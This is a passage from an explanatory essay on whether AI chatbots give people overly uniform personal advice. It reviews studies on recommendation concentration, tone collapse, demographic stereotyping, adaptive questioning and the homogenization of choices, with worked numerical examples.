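Companies have a further reason to worry about getting the same advice as their rivals. Neely points out that competitors who ask the same few models the same question get the same list of risks and the same recommended moves. A strategy can lose much of its value when every rival adopts it, even if it would have suited each company alone. Most personal advice isn't competitive in this way. Someone who reads Frankl loses nothing if a neighbor reads him too, although a degree may be worth less in the job market if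 too many people choose it.

### When agreement is a fault

If we know how many people each option suits, counting a chatbot's recommendations shows the largest number of people they could suit. Among the hundred people with tiring jobs, talking to the manager (A) suits 60, a job search (B) suits 30 and resigning (C) suits 10. Suppose the chatbot recommends A to 90 of them, B to nine and C to one. Even if it knew everything about them, its recommendations could suit at most 60 people with A, nine with B and one with C, or 70 altogether. The other 30 recommendations of A must go to people who need something else.

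If a chatbot recommends option i to rᵢ people and that option suits sᵢ people, at most Σ min(rᵢ, sᵢ) people get a suitable recommendation, assuming that each person gets one recommendation and has one suitable option. The actual number can be lower. If everyone sends the chatbot the same sentence, it can't direct its few recommendations of B and C to the right people, and on average only about 57 people get a suitable one (0.9 × 60 + 0.09 × 30 + 0.01 × 10).

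Collier's percentages show how often models recommend each option, but the formula also needs the share of people each option suits. If an index fund suits 90 of every hundred people with $10,000 to invest and models recommend it to 98, at most 92 can get a recommendation that suits them, and the agreement does almost no harm. A figure of 90 is plausible among people who can leave the money alone for many years, since such a fund spreads risk across many companies and usually charges little. But an index fund is poor advice for someone who has expensive credit card debt or needs the money for next year's rent. Collier's 98% leaves out the answers that named no investment, and some of those may have been the most useful, if they asked about debts or plans before recommending anything.

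Suppose computer science suits 20 of every hundred people who ask what to study, and the chatbot recommends it to 90. At most 30 people can then get a recommendation that suits them, made up of the 20 suited to computer science and the ten who are told something else. The share it suits may be higher, since some people could do well in several fields, but even if it were a reasonable choice for half of those who ask, the maximum would be only 60. Nobody has measured the true share, but people differ so much in their abilities and interests that recommending it to 90% is hard to defend. A wrong choice can also waste years of study.

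Recommending the same life-changing book to everyone does relatively little harm. Many books could suit the same reader, so one title may still serve most people, and anyone who dislikes it can put it down. Identical recommendations do the most harm when people need different things, one option can't substitute for another, and a mistake is hard to undo. Resigning from a job and choosing a degree both meet all three conditions.

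Computer science could be the best single guess for a stranger if it suited more people than any other field. It would be better to ask about the person's interests or to list a few fields and say whom each would suit, but an experiment that records only the field named in each answer may miss both kinds of response.

Agreement among 65 models is weaker evidence that the advice is right if the models are not independent. If 65 independent advisers each had a 60% chance of picking the better of two options, the majority would be right about 95% of the time. If they all took their opinion from the same source, the majority would be right only 60% of the time, as often as a single adviser. Language models learn from much of the same text, so Trabelsi and colleagues do not count agreement among their 11 models as 11 separate confirmations.

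They also found a factual error that all 11 models shared. They noted that the frequency of AI in the recommendation lists is not evidence of bias, because no authority specifies how often AI should appear. They compared the models' salary estimates with US Department of Labor wage records for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 other jobs matched on occupation, state, industry and several other features. The models overestimated salaries by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others.

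In a further test, only the job's title changed. An AI title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%, but the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more. Every model also overestimated how many degrees and certificates AI programs award, compared with similar computing programs. The average difference was 28%.

These errors are a reason to distrust the models' agreement about AI, because a student who compares careers by salary would get a distorted comparison from any of them. The experiment doesn't show that the inflated estimates cause the recommendations. It also doesn't measure whether a particular student would enjoy the work or be good at it, and correct salaries wouldn't show that either.

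### What would show a loss of fit

A study of fit has to begin with people whose circumstances the researchers know. For the tired employees, these include their savings and health, who depends on their income, and whether they have already spoken to the manager. The researchers should collect these facts before anyone sees the chatbot's advice, so that the advice can't influence which facts seem important.

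Advisers who know the facts but haven't read the chatbot's reply would then decide what suits each person. At least two should judge each case separately and mark every option they would endorse. Their disagreements would show how precise the study's standard is. If two good advisers choose the same option for only 70% of the people, a chatbot that matches one of them 70% of the time does as well as the other adviser.

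Human judgment matters here because a language model used as a judge may share the preference under study. If it also favors talking to the manager, it would rate that advice a good fit for nearly everyone. Kempermann and colleagues' safety ratings could contain this kind of error because a model produced them.

The researchers would then compare what suited each person with what the chatbot recommended. An example with two invented chatbots shows why a total score isn't enough. Each cell lists how many people were recommended A, B and C, in that order.

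| Option that suits the person | Number of people | Concentrated chatbot | Balanced chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, talk to the manager | 60 | 60 / 0 / 0 | 47 / 10 / 3 |
| B, look for another job | 30 | 21 / 9 / 0 | 10 / 18 / 2 |
| C, resign | 10 | 9 / 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 / 5 |

Both chatbots give 70 people the right advice. The concentrated one's mistakes all consist of recommending A to people who need something else, and it correctly advises only one of the ten people who should resign. The balanced one correctly advises five of those ten but gives the wrong advice to 13 of the people who need A. Only the concentrated chatbot's mistakes point to mode collapse. The balanced one's are ordinary misjudgment, which more varied answers would not fix.

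The study would also need a version in which the chatbot receives only the original sentence. If knowing people's circumstances doesn't make the advice suit them better, the chatbot is not using what they tell it. If the advice does improve, part of the failure came from missing information. In either case, the study should compare its results with the 60 people a chatbot would serve by recommending A to everyone, since it could reach that score without using any personal information.

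Such a study needs many participants because few people need the rare advice. To show that a chatbot recommends resigning to fewer than 5% of the people who should resign, researchers would need at least 59 such people, even if the chatbot recommended it to none of them. A chatbot with a true rate of 5% would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If ten in every hundred tired employees should resign, a random sample would need about 590 employees to include 59 who should. Targeting people with savings, health problems or failed talks with their managers would require fewer participants, provided that the researchers then weight the groups to match the people who actually ask.

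## Does the advice change with the person and the situation?

A chatbot's advice changes with the person who asks. But the change often depends on a label, such as the person's age or job title, and may have little to do with the circumstances that make one option better than another. The way the chatbot gives advice changes much less.

### One manner for nearly every problem

Kumar and colleagues studied how models give advice rather than what they recommend. They scored each reply on two dimensions. The first is tone, which runs from confrontational (−1) through neutral (0) to soothing (+1). The second is engagement with the person's own choices and the facts of the situation. A reply that distorts the facts or treats the person as powerless scores −2, and one that addresses the person's values and responsibilities in a way they can act on scores +2. The combinations give five approaches,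 which the table illustrates with invented replies to an employee who is tired because they accept every extra task.

| Approach | Tone | Engagement | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healer | Soothing or neutral | Yes | "That sounds exhausting. Which of these tasks matter to you, and which could you refuse?" |
| Stoic | Confrontational | Yes | "You agreed to all of these tasks. You need to start refusing some." |
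| Technician | Neutral | Practical steps only | "List your tasks by hours and book a meeting with your manager." |
| Enabler | Soothing or neutral | Little or none | "None of this is your fault, and it will sort itself out." |
| Doomer | Confrontational | Little or none | "Every job is like this. Get used to it." |

The researchers collected 1,280 posts from 13 Reddit forums, on subjects from personal finance to domestic violence. They compared the top-rated comment on each post with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.4-nano classed 46.2% of the human replies as Healer, compared with 91.3% of Gemini's, 95.5% of Claude's and 99.8% of GPT-5.1's. The effective number of approaches was 3.87 for people and between 1.01 and 1.45 for the models.

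People changed their approach with the subject. On a forum about domestic violence, 26% of their replies fell outside the Healer class. On a forum where readers judge who is to blame in a dispute, 93% did when readers blamed the poster. In those disputes, only 26% of Gemini's replies fell outside it. GPT-5.1's rate did not exceed 1.1% on any subject.

The near-uniformity depends partly on the scoring. A neutral reply counts as Healer if it engages with the person's choices, so the class includes more than reassurance. GPT-5.4-nano's engagement scores also matched one researcher's exactly in only 47% of cases. Two other judges, Gemma and Qwen models, classified 55% to 92% of each model's replies as Healer, but only about 14% of the human replies. All three judges' scores therefore show a large difference between models and people, but only GPT-5.4-nano's show that models almost never vary.

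The difference doesn't mean people give better advice. GPT-5.4-nano classified 41% of the top-rated comments as Enabler or Doomer, and Reddit readers may upvote a comment because it is entertaining or cruel.

To find out when the habit arises, Kumar and colleagues tested Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. GPT-5.4-nano classed 26.9% of the base model's replies as Healer, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after direct preference optimization and 74.0% after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. By this measure, most of the rise came after supervised fine-tuning. Qwen's scores for the same four versions were 5.5%, 24.8%, 46.4% and 40.3%, rising slightly more after preference optimization than after supervised fine-tuning. The base model also needed a different prompt format, which could explain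 part of the first jump.

It is less clear whether the range of approaches narrowed, because the judges disagree. The effective number of approaches fell from 3.73 to 2.33 according to GPT-5.4-nano, but rose from about 2.6 to 3.0 according to the other two judges, which labeled most of the base model's replies as Enabler. If their labels are correct, training mainly replaced one usual approach with another.

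### Why copying people made the advice worse

Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of the finished Olmo model to imitate human replies. One learned the reply alone, one a short plan followed by the reply, and one a reconstructed explanation of the reply followed by the reply. The copies gave more varied replies than the original model, but people ranked the original higher.

The effective number of approaches rose from 2.33 to at least the human level of 4.08, but the copies often used the approaches on the wrong posts. Their agreement with the human reply's approach rose only from 0.08 to about 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also often left out the constructive part of the advice. On the 199 posts where the human reply was Stoic, 57% to 68% of the copies' replies were Doomer. On the 698 posts where the human reply was Healer, 27% to 31% were Enabler, compared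 with 12.5% before training.

In a blind comparison, the 178 raters scored the copies' replies about 1.5 points lower than the original's on a seven-point scale for honesty about risks and responsibilities, and more than a point higher for potential harm. Kumar and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction.

The raters were just as negative when they judged which reply would help the person make progress, even if it was less comforting, so a preference for comfort doesn't explain the ratings. The study fell short of its planned 300 participants. The researchers also excluded 21 people for rushing, but the result held when they were included. The study doesn't show whether approach, wording or content made the replies worse, because the copies learned all three from people at once.

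### Teaching the approach first

A test that involved no training suggested that the approach of a reply could be separated from its wording. The test used 77 posts to which a person had replied with a challenge, constructive or not. When Olmo wrote six replies to a post, the chance that at least one was Stoic was 7.9%. That chance rose to 21.7% when the prompt described the approach of the human reply, although Olmo still wrote every word itself.

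Kumar and colleagues then compared 13 training recipes, which fall into four groups.

- *Imitating people.* These are the three recipes described above.
- *Selecting among the model's own replies.* Olmo wrote a fixed pool of replies to each post, some of them with guidance from the human reply. Five recipes trained it on replies from this pool, which the researchers selected at random, for quality or for closeness to the human approach. Some used supervised fine-tuning and others DPO.
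- *Rewarding new replies.* In three recipes, the model wrote eight new replies to each post during training and earned a reward for quality or for closeness to the human approach.
- *Approach first, then quality.* Two recipes began with selection for the human approach and continued with rewards for quality.

The best results came from a recipe in the last group. It first fine-tuned Olmo on whichever of its own replies came closest to the human approach. It then used reinforcement learning to reward quality, which Gemma rated on tone, understanding, honesty, harm and padding without using the human reply.

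To avoid teaching the model bad advice, the researchers counted only a Healer reply as matching an Enabler comment, and only a Stoic reply as matching a Doomer comment. The model's approach matched on 32.6% of posts after the first step and 40.7% after the second. It challenged people without contempt on 51.0% of the posts that warranted it and 6.4% of those that didn't. The copies trained on human replies challenged people slightly more often where it was warranted, but about twice as often where it wasn't.

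Another 159 people ranked the new model above the original in 49.5% of comparisons when judging what the person would want now, and in 56.3% when judging what would help in the longer term. The second figure is a real but small improvement, with a 95% interval from 52.4% to 60.1%.

The raters also scored the new model's replies 0.21 points higher for potential harm on the seven-point scale, whereas the model judges had scored them 0.36 points lower. A developer relying only on model judges would have concluded that the advice had become safer. The raters were judging other people's problems, so neither study shows what happens to someone who follows the advice.

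### Information that doesn't reach the reply

Olmo's internal state contains information about which approach a post calls for, but its replies make poor use of it. Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that state after the model had processed a post but before it began to answer. The probe predicted whether the post called for support, a challenge or practical help, and its predictions were scored against the constructive form of the human reply. Its accuracy averaged 65.4% across the three, compared with 33% for guessing. Olmo's replies took the right approach only 30.8% of the time. For posts that called for a challenge, the probe was right in 75% of cases and the replies in 5%.

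Much of this information is in the wording of the posts, because a probe that used only the numerical codes for the input words reached 59.9%. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information when it writes.

Even so, training changed the replies much more than the probe. After the two-step recipe, the replies' accuracy rose to 44.9%, while the probe's stayed about the same at 62.3%. With imitation of the human replies alone, the probe's accuracy reached 67.8%, but the replies' accuracy fell to 23.4%. Shifting Olmo's internal state directly toward constructive challenge raised the share of warranted challenges from 16% to 39%, but such shifts did not reliably improve the advice.

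These results all concern how advice is given. A Healer and a Stoic could both tell the tired employee to talk to the manager, one gently and the other bluntly.

### The same question from twelve smokers

The content of advice can vary a good deal with the person, sometimes for the worse. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace and how to quit while pregnant. Each question followed a sentence about one of twelve invented people, aged 16, 21, 40 or 68, who presented themselves as novices, as informed or as experts. Five repetitions and a second round under a special instruction produced 2,880 answers. A program searched the answers for seven kinds of facts, such as prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms and telephone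 quit lines.

Every model named prescription drugs least often to teenagers, with a gap of 32 to 67 percentage points between them and the age group with the highest rate. GPT-5.5, for example, named them in 22% of answers to teenagers and 88% of answers to 40-year-olds. Some of this gap is appropriate, because US guidance doesn't recommend the drugs for minors. But the guidance is based on a lack of evidence, and a chatbot can name a drug while explaining why it isn't the first choice at 16. The program counted recommendations and warnings alike, so it can't show how many omissions came with a suitable explanation.

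The treatment of experts is harder to defend. Five of the six models gave them fewer facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet gave novices 4.2 of the seven facts on average and experts 2.7. One of its answers to a lung specialist who smoked in secret dwelt on the shame healthcare workers feel and included only two of the facts, while a 16-year-old novice got three. A specialist who asks how to quit may already know the facts, but knowing them evidently hasn't been enough. The experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so the claim of expertise may not be the only cause of the gap.

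Pregnancy should have changed the advice most, since guidelines don't recommend the drugs for pregnant women. Yet the models named them in 62% to 90% of answers to the pregnancy question, about as often as in answers to the other questions. Some of these mentions may have been warnings, and the test was artificial because it included 68-year-olds asking about quitting while pregnant.

In the second round, Yousefi and colleagues tested a "factual floor", an instruction to give everyone the same core facts where relevant, with an exception for pregnancy, while leaving tone and wording free. The gap between age groups in how often the models mentioned prescription drugs shrank by 25 to 62 points. Most models also gave more facts, but Grok 4.3's answers became half as long and mentioned health risks less often. The instruction didn't vary by age, so the models now named the drugs in 75% to 100%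 of answers to teenagers. The researchers conclude that a good floor would have to differ for minors.

Like a list of options, a floor could help the tired employee, because everyone would at least hear that resigning is possible. The chatbot could still adapt its explanation to the person.

### When a profile stands in for the person

Developers often personalize a model by giving it a short demographic profile. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 participants in the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and priorities. Seven models answered 55 of its questions, once with no information about the person and once with a profile that included age, education and occupation. The profile brought five of the models' answers closer to the person's own. The average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613 for GPT-5.1 and from 0.336 to 0.605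 for Llama-3.1-70B.

The profiles also pulled people toward the middle of their group. Suppose the typical answers in a group are 5 and 5 on two questions, and one member answers 9 and 2. That person is √(4² + 3²) = 5 from the group's center. If a model predicts 6 and 5 for them, the prediction is only 1 from the center, so it makes the person look more typical than they are. A randomly chosen member of the same group would be closer to the center than the person about 50% of the time. GPT-5.1's predictions were closer for 80.8% of people, and Qwen2.5-72B's for 83.2%.

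A rate above 50% isn't necessarily a mistake, because even an ideal forecaster with only a few demographic facts would guess near the group's center. But two other findings suggest stereotyping. The profile made Qwen2.5-7B less accurate while still pulling its predictions for 69.4% of people toward the center, and five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between groups.

Suppose that 50 of the hundred tired employees are younger, 50 are older, and the two groups have somewhat different needs.

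| | Need A (talk to manager) | Need B (look for another job) | Need C (resign) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 younger employees | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 50 older employees | 40 | 5 | 5 |

A chatbot that knows only the age group does best by recommending B to the younger employees and A to the older ones. It then serves 25 + 40 = 65 people, five more than if it recommended A to everyone. But each group still gets a single standard answer, so the 20 younger employees who need to talk to their manager no longer get that advice, and nobody hears about resigning. If the most common need were the same in both groups, knowing the age group wouldn't help.

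A conversation contains more information about a person than a profile does. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profile with a simulated chat about careers or investments, the average rate of pull toward the center fell from 66% to 44%. In a check of 80 real conversations, three of four models also moved away from the center.

However, answers that move away from the group's don't necessarily get closer to the person's own. GPT-5.1's answers had a correlation of 0.539 with people's own after a chat about careers and 0.574 after one about investments, both lower than the 0.584 with no information. More detail can even strengthen the stereotype. In a preliminary test, adding notes about values to GPT-5.1's demographic profiles raised the rate of pull from 81.4% to 93.3%.

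### What people write and what the model adds

Collier found that specific details shift a model's recommendations, and research on financial advice shows which details do. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 American adults write their own requests for help with spending and investing. They replaced the ages, incomes and savings in these requests with those of simulated people, sent the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated following its advice from age 22.

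GPT-5.2 sensibly adjusted its advice to what people wrote about. Among people with similar incomes and wealth, it recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of their income when the request mentioned financial hardship. When the request mentioned the state of the economy, usually a worry about inflation or recession, it recommended saving about four points more and holding two points less in stocks.

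The researchers also separated the effect of what people write from the effect of a label. They took the 83% of requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. The model recommended a share of diversified stock funds that was 0.96 points lower for requests written by women than for those written by men, whatever the label. The label "woman" lowered the share by another 0.54 points when the rest of the text was identical. So about two thirds of the gap came from what people wrote and one third from the label. Labels for race had no clear effect.

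Both effects are too small for one user to notice, because the recommended share of stocks typically varied by 6.5 percentage points when the researchers repeated the same request five times. But small differences can accumulate over a lifetime. In simulations with the original requests, the advice given in response to women's requests left people with about $60,000 (4%) less at age 60 than the advice given in response to men's.

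Women in the study wrote more about debt and safe savings, and men wrote more about stocks. If this reflects their goals, different advice may suit them better. The gender label adds only an assumption about women in general, yet it changes the advice for a woman whose request is identical to a man's.

But even what people write can be a poor guide to their needs. Requests from people who scored lower on a test of financial knowledge also led to a smaller share of money in stocks, even though the simulated people started with the same finances and faced the same economic luck.

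GPT-5.2 often gave standard answers too. 31% of its recommended saving rates were multiples of 10%, and more than 98% of its recommended retirement withdrawals were at or below 4% of savings, a popular rule of thumb. When people lost their jobs, it recommended cutting spending by about half, roughly as much as their income had fallen, even if they had savings to live on.

This last fault did not come mainly from missing information. When Choukhmane and colleagues added each person's full finances to the requests, the advice after a job loss stayed nearly the same. They got better results with a structured prompt that also told the model to act as a professional adviser and plan over the person's whole life. A model can therefore have the relevant facts and still need instructions to use them well.

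### Choosing what to ask

A chatbot can also ask for the information it needs, but its questions can collapse too. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing questions for simulated users. The model had five questions and could ask about roughly 15 features of an answer, such as its tone or level of detail. Each user cared about only two to four of these features on average.

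One model was trained by reinforcement learning to ask users questions, with a reward only for the final answer. On a medical problem, it asked eight users the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. The users had entirely different preferences, and none of them cared about any of these topics. Each user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model continued with its list. A reward for the final answer doesn't show which questions helped, so training can settle on a fixed list that works tolerably on average.

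The researchers' own method begins with complete profiles of earlier users, from which it learns which preferences tend to go together. For example, users who dislike a conversational tone may tend to want formal definitions. The method then uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what kind of user it is dealing with after each reply:

P(kind of user | all replies) ∝ P(latest reply | kind of user) × P(kind of user | earlier replies)

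It can then pick the question expected to reduce uncertainty about the user the most (the one with the largest expected information gain). When two users gave different replies to the same question, this method asked them different next questions in 39% to 62% of cases, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model.

Bose and colleagues scored the final answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. The Bayesian method averaged 80.8 and the trained model 68.5. A baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user had the population's average preferences scored about 75.5. The trained model's questions therefore led to worse answers than asking nothing, while the Bayesian method's questions added about five points.

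Asking varied questions isn't enough either. A model trained for general conversation changed its next question in 28% to 44% of cases, but scored only 20 to 26, because it asked about generic topics such as the user's background.

Most of the Bayesian method's advantage came from inferring preferences it hadn't asked about. Random questions with the same inference did almost as well, and needed only about one more question to match it. Such inferences carry the same risk as a demographic profile, since a user who dislikes both a conversational tone and formal definitions would get the wrong answer. Real users may also be less consistent than simulated ones. The experiment covered only preferences about how to answer, not what to recommend.

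We can make the same calculation for the hundred tired employees. A question that reveals only whether talking to the manager (A) suits the person has an expected information gain of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.67, compared with 0.33 for a question that reveals only whether resigning (C) does. The chatbot would therefore ask about A first. If it stopped there and recommended a job search (B) to everyone else, it would fail the ten people who should resign, the group with the rarest need.

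### Which details improve fit

The relevance of personal information seems to matter more than the amount. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, compared several kinds of information on the same task. They used questionnaire results from 152 people on the importance of 19 values, such as security, achievement and care for others. They also had a model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. Such conflicts also appeared in 25% of the personal advice requests in a sample of real chatbot conversations.

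A judge model then scored the values expressed in Llama-3.1-8B's replies, and the researchers compared these scores with the person's own priorities. With no personal information, the rank correlation was 0.131. Adding the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity left it almost unchanged at 0.133.

The full list of 19 values raised it to 0.292, but a shorter prompt raised it to 0.372. To write the shorter prompt, the researchers multiplied each value's importance to the person by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). They included the two highest-scoring values and relevant values the person considered unimportant.

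Combining this prompt with extra training for each value raised the correlation to 0.522 but made the reasoning somewhat worse. The replies were still the poorest match for people who put power or achievement first. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these priorities conflict with the model's caring and cautious defaults.

The test favors the short prompt because that prompt names the values the judge looks for. Human readers noticed less of a difference, rating the selected values only 0.19 points more prominent than in ordinary replies on a six-point scale. Matching someone's values also doesn't guarantee suitable advice, since a person may value freedom over security and still have no savings to live on after resigning.

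The details most likely to make advice fit the person better are those that distinguish people who need different options. For the tired employee, these include what they can afford, what they have already tried and which of the values at stake matter to them. Age, gender and job title help only to the extent that they correlate with such facts. Otherwise, they mostly replace the general standard answer with a group's standard answer.

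This conclusion is partly an inference, because none of these studies checked whether the recommendations suited real people who had asked for advice. The right details may also fail to change the advice, as happened when GPT-5.2 had people's full finances, but they at least make a better choice possible. For example, a chatbot has little reason to prefer any of the three options if an employee writes only "I'm a 45-year-old nurse and my job is wearing me out", but it has a good reason not to recommend a third talk with the manager if the employee adds that the first two changed nothing.

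## Does shared advice make people more alike?

Chatbots can give people the same advice without making their lives more alike. The advice makes people's choices more similar only if many of them ask, get the same answer, and follow it.

Suppose that without a chatbot, 60 of the hundred tired employees would talk to their manager, 30 would look for another job and 10 would resign. Now suppose half of them ask a chatbot that always recommends talking to the manager, and three quarters of those who ask follow its advice. On average, 75 people then talk to their manager, about 19 look for another job and 6 resign. The effective number of options falls from 2.5 to 2.0. If only one person in ten asked, the number who talk to their manager would rise only from 60 to 63.

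People seem to follow such advice. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomized trial with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a health, career or relationship problem, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The rate was lower for career advice, at 64.8%, but people reported following high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice. These self-reports are a loose measure, since 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice.

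How similarly people ask for advice depends on the subject. The requests for financial help that Choukhmane and colleagues collected differed enough to account for much of the variation in GPT-5.2's advice. A question that only asks which book to read or what to study leaves less room for differences.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Most experiments on people have used creative tasks. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Across the two groups with access to GPT-4, 88% of writers requested at least one idea.

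Another 600 people, who didn't know about the AI help, rated the stories. Stories by writers who could get up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (how suitable and publishable they were). The least creative writers, as measured by a word test they took beforehand, gained the most, while the most creative gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how close each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one AI idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These shifts are small, but the scores of the stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases equal about 11% and 9% of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the AI while the collection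 as a whole becomes less varied.

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), a meta-analysis of 19 studies with 61 effect sizes, provides the best current estimate of the effect. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, or a third of a standard deviation. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen piece of work made with AI is more typical of its group than one made without AI about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI had no effect. Publication bias did not explain the result.

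The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of improving public transportation, as opposed to an open-ended exercise such as listing uses for a paperclip. Personal advice also starts from a defined problem, so it may show more convergence too. The meta-analysis found signs that people's work remains more alike when they later work without AI, and that the effect also appears in essays and artworks outside the laboratory. Both findings rest on only a few studies.

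*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, uses personal statements from 372,793 college applicants to study whether language models make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. This is a larger test, outside the laboratory, and applicants have a good deal at stake, but a personal statement is still a piece of writing rather than a decision about how to live.

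### Advice written after a conversation

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a different result from an experiment with advice. In it, 200 American adults wrote advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with a GPT, Claude or Gemini model that the researchers had told to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

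People used some of what their chatbot wrote in their own advice. This advice was closer in wording and meaning to the chatbot's replies than to the replies the same model gave another participant about the same dilemma. The overlap in content words was 5 to 7 percentage points higher. People weren't copying whole phrases, though, since the longest shared sequence averaged about one and a half content words.

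Yet the advice written by people who had talked to a chatbot did not become detectably more alike, compared with advice from the group that read the summary. In a simplified two-dimensional map of the texts' meaning, the dilemma each text addressed explained 81% of the variation, while the writer's experimental group explained only 0.6%.

Two of the conditions for convergence were much weaker in Rahman and colleagues' experiment than in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. The story writers all received ideas from the same fixed request, and each idea was a ready-made plot. Rahman and colleagues' participants typed their own messages after a shared opening question, and the chatbot gave them no recommendation. The lack of a recommendation may matter more than the varied questions, because each model's replies were very similar across participants (a mean similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared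 with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages). Ordinary personal advice falls between the two experiments, since users write their own questions but often get a recommendation.

The study could also have missed some convergence. Its comparison group had also read an AI-written summary, the same one for everyone with the same dilemma. If reading the summary and talking to a chatbot both made advice more alike, the comparison would show little difference. The researchers also did not record which option each person recommended, so they could have missed agreement between two people who wrote quite different texts but both recommended taking the job.

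The conversations briefly moved people in a common direction. On a six-point questionnaire about values, those who had talked to a chatbot shifted 0.31 to 0.43 points toward personal interests, mainly ambition and achievement, relative to the comparison group. The difference was gone by the next task.

Advice that pushes everyone in the same direction can make a group's decisions either more or less alike. If 60 of 100 people would have recommended the job in the other city, persuading 10 more makes the group more uniform. If only 40 would have recommended it, persuading 10 more splits the group evenly.

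### Why a more accurate adviser can leave everyone worse off

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that it can lower the average quality of decisions even when the algorithm is more accurate than any of the advisers it replaces.

In the model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm takes the best remaining candidate on its ranking. It can get that ranking from its own human evaluator or from an algorithm that gives both firms the same one.

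1. If the rival uses its own evaluator, a firm does best with the algorithm, which is more accurate and still independent of the rival's list.
2. If the rival uses the algorithm, sharing it has a drawback. Whichever firm hires second gets only the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator might supply a fresh first choice. If the two sources were equally accurate, the fresh first choice would be better on average, under a condition that holds in several standard models of ranking.
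3. The algorithm must therefore be more accurate by some margin before a firm prefers to share it. Just above that margin, both firms choose it, but each does hardly better than it would by keeping its evaluator while the rival used the algorithm.
4. Each firm would do better still if both kept their evaluators, because a less accurate rival more often leaves a good candidate behind. Both firms therefore choose the algorithm and end up worse off than if neither had it.

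An invented example shows the size of the effect. There are three candidates, and only one is good. The human evaluators rank the good candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either ranks a bad candidate first, the order is otherwise random. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
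|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

A firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms choose it, each has a 42.5% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 44% when neither does. The chance that either firm hires that candidate falls from 88% to 85%, because using the same list twice corrects fewer mistakes than using two independent judgments.

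In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm ranks the good candidate first between about 67% and 76% of the time. If it is more accurate than that, both firms are better off sharing it. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of only about 4% in one of their examples, and in one standard model of ranking, monoculture does no harm.

Earlier work left open how large the loss could become. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit for any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm picks the source that is best for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what it would be under the best possible choice of sources.

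The guarantee assumes that no candidate has negative value and that every ranking is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. Systematic bias can break the second assumption, which weakens the guarantee. Trabelsi and colleagues found that all 11 of their models gave inflated salary estimates for AI jobs, which is the kind of shared error that could break this assumption.

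This argument applies to advice only when people compete for the same thing, such as an apartment, a job or a place in a course.

### Shared mistakes and crowded choices

Shared advice also leads people to make the same mistakes at the same time. Suppose a thousand people ask the same question and any adviser has a 10% chance of answering it wrongly. With a thousand independent advisers, about 100 people get a wrong answer. With one shared answer, there is a 90% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 10% chance that everyone does. The average number of wrong answers is the same, but a thousand simultaneous failures may be much harder to absorb. The mistake is also harder to notice, because nobody has a friend who did something else and did better.

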